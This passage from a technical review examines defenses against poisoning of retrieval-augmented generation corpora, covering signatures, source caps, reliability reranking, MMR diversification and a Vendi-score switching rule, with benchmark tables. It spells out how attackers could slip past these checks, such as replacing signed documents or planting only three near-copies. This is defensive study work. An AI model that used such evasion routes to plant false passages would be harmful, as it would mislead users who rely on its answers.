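Signatures did nothing against insiders, who already had valid identities. The comparison with authoritative documents stopped them only when they added new documents. When an insider replaced 20 existing documents with versions that changed one number, the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. RAGShield doesn't apply those checks to documents already in the collection, and the altered versions had an average similarity of 0.996 to the originals.

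A cap wouldn't have helped against the replacements either, because they didn't increase the number of passages from any source. Patil suggests storing a hash of every approved document, which would reveal when one had been replaced.

The attacks succeeded no more than 13% of the time even without a defense, so the 0% results are less impressive than they look. Patil also argues that if a fraction p of the documents have signatures, attack success can't exceed (1 − p) times its undefended rate. This is doubtful if the system still accepts new unsigned documents. Zou and colleagues needed only five passages among millions, so an attacker can succeed even when unsigned documents are a tiny share of the collection. Patil's results come from the first version of the paper, and Kapelinski and Kreutz note that the current version addresses a different problem.

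Source records are also useful after an attack. Kapelinski and Kreutz's system, RAGtrap, keeps a signed record of who supplied each passage, so an operator can delete everything from a compromised source and keep the rest. This is like setting that source's cap to zero, but someone first has to discover that the source is compromised.

### Weighting sources by type

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested a simpler way to use source information. It multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The collection had 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. For each of ten queries, the system chose five documents from a pool of 15.

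The misleading documents' share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%. It fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The share of relevant documents rose much more, from 48% to 72%. However, the researchers defined relevance by topic, not source, so the increase is weak evidence that the selected documents were more accurate.

The small effect is surprising because the penalties are large. A misleading AI-generated document with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.24, so a peer-reviewed document with a similarity of 0.26 would rank above it. The pools may have contained too few documents from better sources to replace the misleading ones. With only ten queries, the difference could also be due to chance.

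The misleading documents were all correctly labeled as user-generated or AI-generated. Such documents were harder to suppress when the researchers labeled them as more reliable types of source.

Reliability scores and caps have different weaknesses, so they could work well together. With reliability scores alone, a trusted site can fill every slot, which is dangerous if someone compromises it. A cap limits that site but treats five new domains the same as five established ones. Giving unknown sites a low score would make new domains less useful to an attacker, though it would also put legitimate new sites at a disadvantage.

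### When one source has most of the answer

A cap can remove passages that the model needs. A question about replacing a pump may require four sections of the manufacturer's manual, on cutting the power, draining the system, removing the old part and fitting the new one. With a cap of two, the model receives only half of the instructions. A statute may put the general rule, the definitions and the exceptions in separate sections, so a cap can exclude an exception and make the answer wrong.

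The cap may even give the attacker more slots. Suppose the manual's six relevant passages rank first, followed by six false passages, two from each of three sites. With k = 10 and no cap, the model receives six correct passages and four false ones. A cap of two per source removes four of the manual's passages and none of the attacker's. The model then receives two correct passages, all six false ones and two others from further down the pool.

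The simplest solution is to exempt sources the operator knows are authoritative, much as Google allows extra listings when one site is especially relevant. A support chatbot could take any number of passages from the company's own manuals but only one from each outside website. The operator should keep the list of exempt sources separate from the documents, so that an attacker can't claim an exemption by changing a label. The cap doesn't protect against tampering with exempt documents, so these need other checks, such as Patil's stored hashes.

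Another option is to keep the cap but let each slot hold more text. Qdrant's grouping function can attach a parent record to each group, so a match on one paragraph could bring in the whole chapter. The manual would then take one slot and still supply all four steps. But the prompt would be longer, and a planted document that took a slot could also add more text to it.

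## What diversification costs on ordinary queries

Like a per-source cap, maximal marginal relevance (MMR) can remove passages that the model needs. Once an operator turns it on, this can happen on any question, although attackers target very few of them. *Finding the Right Balance*, an October 2026 study by Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, isolates this effect by changing only how the system selects passages from a fixed candidate pool.

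### Clean HotpotQA pools

Answering a HotpotQA question requires two passages from different Wikipedia articles. Brouillette and colleagues gave each of 7,405 questions a pool of 80 to 120 passages, and every method picked five from the same pool. They use "nearest-neighbor selection" to mean plain top-k retrieval.

Their main measure is coverage, the share of the needed evidence that reaches the top five:

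coverage = needed passages picked / needed passages in the pool

A question with two needed passages in its pool scores 0%, 50% or 100%. The pools lack about 5% of the needed passages. The formula leaves these out, so coverage depends only on the selection.

Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from August 2026, then answered the questions from the five passages. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, the average cosine similarity between the passages picked, and coverage. A lower λ puts more weight on diversity.

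| Selection | Coverage | Exact-match answers | Similarity between picked passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 78.7% | 50.8% | 0.55 |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 78.0% | 50.3% | 0.54 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8% | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 58.6% | 41.6% | 0.43 |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 48.1% | 36.4% | 0.37 |

MMR made the selected passages less alike, but it lost evidence at every setting. LangChain's default of 0.5 lowered coverage by 20 points and exact-match accuracy by 9 points. Accuracy fell less than coverage, probably because the model can answer some questions from one passage or from memory.

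A setting of λ = 0.9 loses very few correct answers, but it also gives very little protection. In the earlier example with five near-copies, λ = 0.9 would keep all five, while λ = 0.7 would keep only one. On these figures, that protection means about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

One HotpotQA question needs two Wikipedia articles, "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Nearest-neighbor selection picked the first and filled the other four slots with honours lists from 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927. MMR with λ = 0.5 also kept the 1925 list, but replaced the other lists with articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath. Both methods missed "George V", and none of the four articles MMR added helped answer the question.

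Brouillette and colleagues suggest that the different facts a question needs tend to lie close together in embedding space, near the question itself. MMR pushes the selection outward, to related passages that don't contain the answer.

Better tuning wouldn't recover much. In a calculation where the system could look at the correct evidence and choose the best method and setting for each question, coverage on the clean pools improved for only 5.8% of questions, and the average rose by 3.1 points.

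### Other collections and rerankers

MMR also lowered ranking quality on five tasks from BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks. The table compares nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality shown on a scale from 0 to 100, for nearest-neighbor selection and MMR with λ = 0.5.

| Task | Nearest neighbor | MMR |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact, scientific claims | 64.1 | 52.9 |
| FiQA, financial questions | 41.7 | 29.6 |
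| TREC-COVID, research on COVID-19 | 66.1 | 37.0 |
| Touché, arguments on contested questions | 25.2 | 10.9 |
| ArguAna, counterarguments | 38.3 | 0.2 |

Some of these tasks have few queries (TREC-COVID has only 50), so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. In ArguAna, the query is an argument and the only relevant document is a counterargument very close to it.

The formula may explain why MMR failed so completely there. If the first passage picked is almost identical to the query, its similarity to any other passage almost equals that passage's relevance, so at λ = 0.5 the reward and the penalty cancel. Relevance then no longer affects which passage comes second, and at lower values of λ MMR ranks less relevant passages higher. A poisoned passage that closely copies the question could have a similar effect, taking the first slot and making MMR worse at filling the second.

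Many systems rerank the pool before they select from it. Brouillette and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a reranker. On HotpotQA, the reranker alone raised the share of needed passages in the top five from 74.8% to 89.6%. (This measure also counts passages missing from the pool.) Applying MMR afterward, at its best setting of 0.7, lowered the share on all four question sets:

| Question set | Needed passages, reranker only | Needed passages, with MMR | Exact match, reranker only | Exact match, with MMR |
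|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 89.6% | 84.6% | 41.0% | 38.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 90.6% | 71.0% | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| MuSiQue | 74.3% | 52.7% | 26.0% | 18.5% |
| Natural Questions | 23.5% | 16.3% | 33.0% | 29.7% |

Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue also need several passages. A small, older model, flan-t5-base, generated these answers, so the percentages aren't comparable with those from Qwen3.8-27B.

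Most other comparisons also find that MMR worsens results. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored how directly answers addressed the question. MMR had the lowest score of the retrieval methods, 0.658, and a reranker had the highest, 0.701. That gap is small compared with the drop to 0.287 when no text was retrieved. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that MMR consistently lowered nDCG@10 in collections devoted to one field.

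The results in *RAG-NIMBF* (2026) are more mixed. Switching from similarity search to MMR made answers more faithful to the retrieved text for two models, by five and six percentage points, and less faithful for three others, by one to four points. The paper attributes the difference to model size, but that can't be the whole explanation, because answers became less faithful with Qwen3.6-27B and more faithful with the larger Qwen3-32B.

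### Losing a copy or an independent account

A second passage that supports the same fact does not increase coverage. Ignoring it makes sense if the extra support doesn't help the model, and whether it helps depends on the kind of support.

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested this using questions about invented events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Four small models (1 to 12 billion parameters) received up to five documents that all supported the correct answer. The documents were exact copies, paraphrases by a language model, or texts from different genres, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry.

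Adding documents from different genres improved correctness by 17% to 47%, while adding exact copies or paraphrases didn't significantly improve the answers. The benefit remained in a repeat test on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's wording, so it didn't come from adding a document that stated the answer more clearly.

Collapsing honest near-copies should therefore do little harm to accuracy on ordinary questions, since one copy remains. Removing separately written accounts of the same fact could do a lot more. A similarity score can't always distinguish these cases, and GuardRAG lost accuracy when it deleted whole clusters of honest paraphrases. Ross and colleagues included no false documents, so their results don't show how much honest copies help when the model also reads a contradictory claim.

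Brouillette and colleagues also ran a near-duplicate filter but left it out of their tables. Their published results therefore show the effect of MMR on these pools, but not of collapsing near-duplicates.

### When copies fill the pool

MMR becomes useful when the pool contains many copies. Brouillette and colleagues showed this by adding copies of passages with their sentences reordered. They made half of the copies from needed passages and half from random ones, then cut each pool back to its original size. A copy of a needed passage counts as the same piece of evidence, so picking both earns no extra credit.

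They tuned λ separately at each level. Near-duplicate pairs are those with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The clean figures differ slightly from those above because this table comes from a rerun.

| Copies added, relative to pool size | Near-duplicate pairs | Nearest-neighbor coverage | Tuned MMR coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.0% | 78.2% |
| 5% | 0.12% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10% | 0.30% | 71.4% | 73.2% |
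| 15% | 0.54% | 62.1% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| 100% | 14.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

The crossover, where MMR starts to do better, lies between 0.12% and 0.30% of pairs matching. In a pool of 100 passages, that is about 6 to 15 of the 4,950 pairs.

Nearest-neighbor coverage levels off just above 50%, which is the score for finding one of two needed passages. Copies of the first needed passage take the slots that the second would have filled. MMR penalizes those copies, so its coverage hardly changes as their number grows.

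Extra copies of a passage do no harm when a question needs only that passage, so the benefit of diversification depends on how many passages a question needs. In SciFact, 92% of queries have a single relevant document, and tuned MMR didn't differ significantly from nearest-neighbor selection at any level of copying. FiQA queries typically have two or three relevant documents, and diversification raised coverage on them by up to 11.3 points.

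SciFact and FiQA differ in other ways too, so a comparison within one question set is more convincing. On MuSiQue's original pools, the researchers' own diversity method raised coverage by 1.1 points for two-step questions, 3.3 for three-step questions and 4.8 for four-step questions. Mild MMR showed the same trend.

Answer accuracy followed coverage. With Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, the exact-match rate under nearest-neighbor selection fell from 50.8% on clean pools to 41.7% at the heaviest level of copying. With MMR at λ = 0.7, the rate was almost the same on both, at 47.6% and 47.8%. MMR therefore lowers exact match by 3.2 points on a clean pool and raises it by 6.1 on a heavily copied one. If a system saw only these two kinds of pool, leaving MMR on would raise overall accuracy once more than about a third of questions had the copied kind.

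This test is deliberately severe because half of the copies are taken from needed passages. The researchers also tried a more natural source of repetition, splitting passages into overlapping 60-word chunks. With 75% overlap on HotpotQA, coverage was 75.0% for nearest-neighbor and 76.6% for tuned MMR. The gap was much wider on MuSiQue, where nearest-neighbor reached 73.2% and tuned MMR 85.0%. Both figures may be too high, because any chunk from a needed passage counts as evidence, even if it doesn't contain the relevant sentence.

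Many companies' collections are probably more repetitive than Wikipedia. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) measured redundancy of 63% in financial filings, 50% in patents and 25% in the U.S. Code, all much higher than in a general Wikipedia collection. They use a different measure, so these percentages don't show whether such collections lie past the crossover. An operator can find out by counting near-duplicate pairs in the pools for a sample of real questions.

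An operator who can't measure this and has to pick one method risks a large loss either way. For HotpotQA, λ = 0.7 was the safest fixed choice. Its coverage was at most 6.3 points below that of the best method for the pool, compared with up to 22.2 points for nearest-neighbor selection.

### Why Vendi-RAG and DF-RAG report gains

Two systems built around diversity have reported better answers on the same kinds of question. Both change much more than the selection step.

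*Vendi-RAG* (Rezaei and Dieng, 2025) describes a system that searches repeatedly. It first retrieves documents using a score weighted 80% toward diversity and 20% toward similarity to the question. One language model reasons through the documents and writes an answer, and another grades it. If the grade is too low, the system rewrites the question, adjusts the weight on diversity and searches again.

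With GPT-3.5, Rezaei and Dieng's system reached 58.4% accuracy on HotpotQA, compared with 47.0% for Adaptive-RAG, an earlier system that also searches in several steps. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 4.2%, which doesn't match its results table. The gain in exact match was smaller, from 40.4% to 42.2%. They didn't test the diversity score without the grading and rewriting, so their results can't show how much of the gain comes from diversity.

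*DF-RAG* (Khan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of diversification. It uses a variant of MMR that rewards a passage's distance from the average of those already picked. For each question, the system builds ten sets of five passages, each with a different λ. One language-model call breaks the question into steps, and further calls score how well each set supports those steps. The system then answers from the highest-scoring set.

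The table shows F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer, for Llama 3.3 70B with 100-word passages.

| Question set | Plain retrieval | Best single λ | λ chosen for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.1 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| MuSiQue | 29.9 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.8 | 54.8 | 58.1 |

On HotpotQA, about two-thirds of the gain comes from choosing λ for each question, with a language model checking the evidence. The gain from a single λ is also somewhat overstated, because Khan and colleagues picked the value with the best score on each question set. Their range included λ = 1, which is plain retrieval, so the selected score could not be lower than plain retrieval's. With 200-word passages, the gain from a single λ on HotpotQA disappeared.

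One of their examples does show a benefit. The question was where the performer of the song "Ruleta" was born. Plain retrieval returned several passages about the song, and the model answered "Romania". The more diverse set included a passage about the singer, Inna, and the model correctly answered "Mangalia". The song passages had crowded out the second fact much as duplicates would have, although they weren't copies of one another.

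Brouillette and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy. DF-RAG cuts long texts into chunks, so many candidates come from the same article, and Vendi-RAG may fetch overlapping material each time it searches. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure redundancy in either system's candidate pools. In their test with chunks that didn't overlap, tuned MMR still scored slightly below nearest-neighbor selection on HotpotQA, 77.6% to 78.1%, so chunking alone may not explain DF-RAG's gains. DF-RAG's older embedding model could be another reason, since MMR began to help at a lower level of copying when they used a weaker one.

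### Diversifying only when the results repeat

Brouillette and colleagues propose a way to adapt to each question that takes less computation. The system runs nearest-neighbor selection, estimates how many distinct passages the top k contain, and switches to MMR only if that is fewer than the pieces of evidence the question needs.

The estimate is the Vendi score. To calculate it, the software puts the cosine similarities of the k passages in a k-by-k table, divides every entry by k, and finds the table's eigenvalues. These are k numbers that add up to 1 and show how evenly the passages spread over different directions. If the eigenvalues are μ₁ to μₖ, the score is

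T = exp(−Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ)

Five identical passages have one eigenvalue of 1 and four of 0, so T = 1. Five passages with no similarity to one another have five eigenvalues of 0.2, so T = 5. If a query needs h pieces of evidence, the system uses MMR when T is less than the smaller of h and k. The calculation takes about 20 microseconds.

On HotpotQA, where h = 2, the rule came close to the better of nearest-neighbor selection and MMR at each level of copying. It switched to MMR for 0.7% of questions on clean pools and 93% on the most heavily copied ones. On clean pools, its coverage was 78.7%, the same as nearest-neighbor selection, so it avoided the loss that MMR causes there. On the most heavily copied pools, its coverage was 74.3%, close to the 74.6% for MMR at λ = 0.7. The share of exact-match answers was 50.8% on clean pools and 47.8% on the most heavily copied ones.

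The threshold doesn't have to be exact. The best value when fitted to the data was 1.83, and anything from 1.5 to 2.5 did almost as well on average. The rule also worked with other embedding models and most other question sets, although it lowered scores by about a point on FiQA's cleaner pools and by up to two on TREC-COVID's. A bigger uncertainty is h, which the researchers took from the benchmarks' annotations. A real system would have to estimate it, and the researchers didn't test the rule with estimates.

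### Would an attack trigger the rule?

The study contains no attacker. Its copies are honest text, its coverage measure doesn't account for false passages, and the researchers say they didn't test injected paraphrases. The 22-point gain from MMR on heavily copied pools is therefore not evidence that MMR defends against poisoning. However, the formula for T gives some idea of which attacks would make the system switch to MMR.

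If every pair of five passages has similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 4s)/5 and the other four are (1 − s)/5. Clean HotpotQA pools have an average similarity of 0.55, which gives T = 3.2, close to the measured value of 3.1. T falls below 2 when s exceeds about 0.79. The table applies the same method to several attacks. "Ordinary" passages have a similarity of 0.55 to every other passage, and near-copies have a similarity of 0.95 to one another.

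| Five retrieved passages | T | Switches to MMR when h = 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary | 3.2 | No |
| Three near-copies, two ordinary | 2.2 | No |
| Four near-copies, one ordinary | 1.7 | Yes |
| Five near-copies | 1.3 | Yes |
| Five from PoisonedRAG, similarity 0.90 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Five from *Divide and Doubt*, similarity 0.71 | 2.4 | No |

The rule would detect a list full of near-copies, but an attacker could avoid detection by planting only three, which was usually enough to produce the false answer in the PaLM 2 experiment. An attacker could also fill all five slots with varied passages without triggering the rule.

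Raising the threshold to 2.5 would catch both of the attacks that T = 2 misses in this table, but only by a thin margin. On HotpotQA, that threshold performed within half a point of the best one, averaged over all levels of copying. Performance could drop more on clean pools alone, because more unpoisoned lists would fall below the threshold. The similarities for PoisonedRAG and *Divide and Doubt* were also computed with a different embedding model, Contriever, so an operator would need to recalculate them.

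Agreement among correct passages can also trigger the rule. Suppose four retrieved passages are near-copies of a correct report and the fifth is a false passage unlike the others. T is about 1.7, so the system switches to MMR, which ranks the false passage above three of the correct ones.

For questions that need one piece of evidence, the rule never switches to MMR. T can't be lower than 1, so it can't fall below a threshold of 1, even if all five passages are identical. That is reasonable in the study, where extra copies of a correct passage do no harm to such a question. But copies of a false passage can push the only correct one out of the list. "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" needs one fact, and so do most questions in Natural Questions, so the published rule would do nothing against many of the attacks that researchers have tested. To use it as a defense, an operator would have to set the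 threshold to at least 2 for single-fact questions as well.
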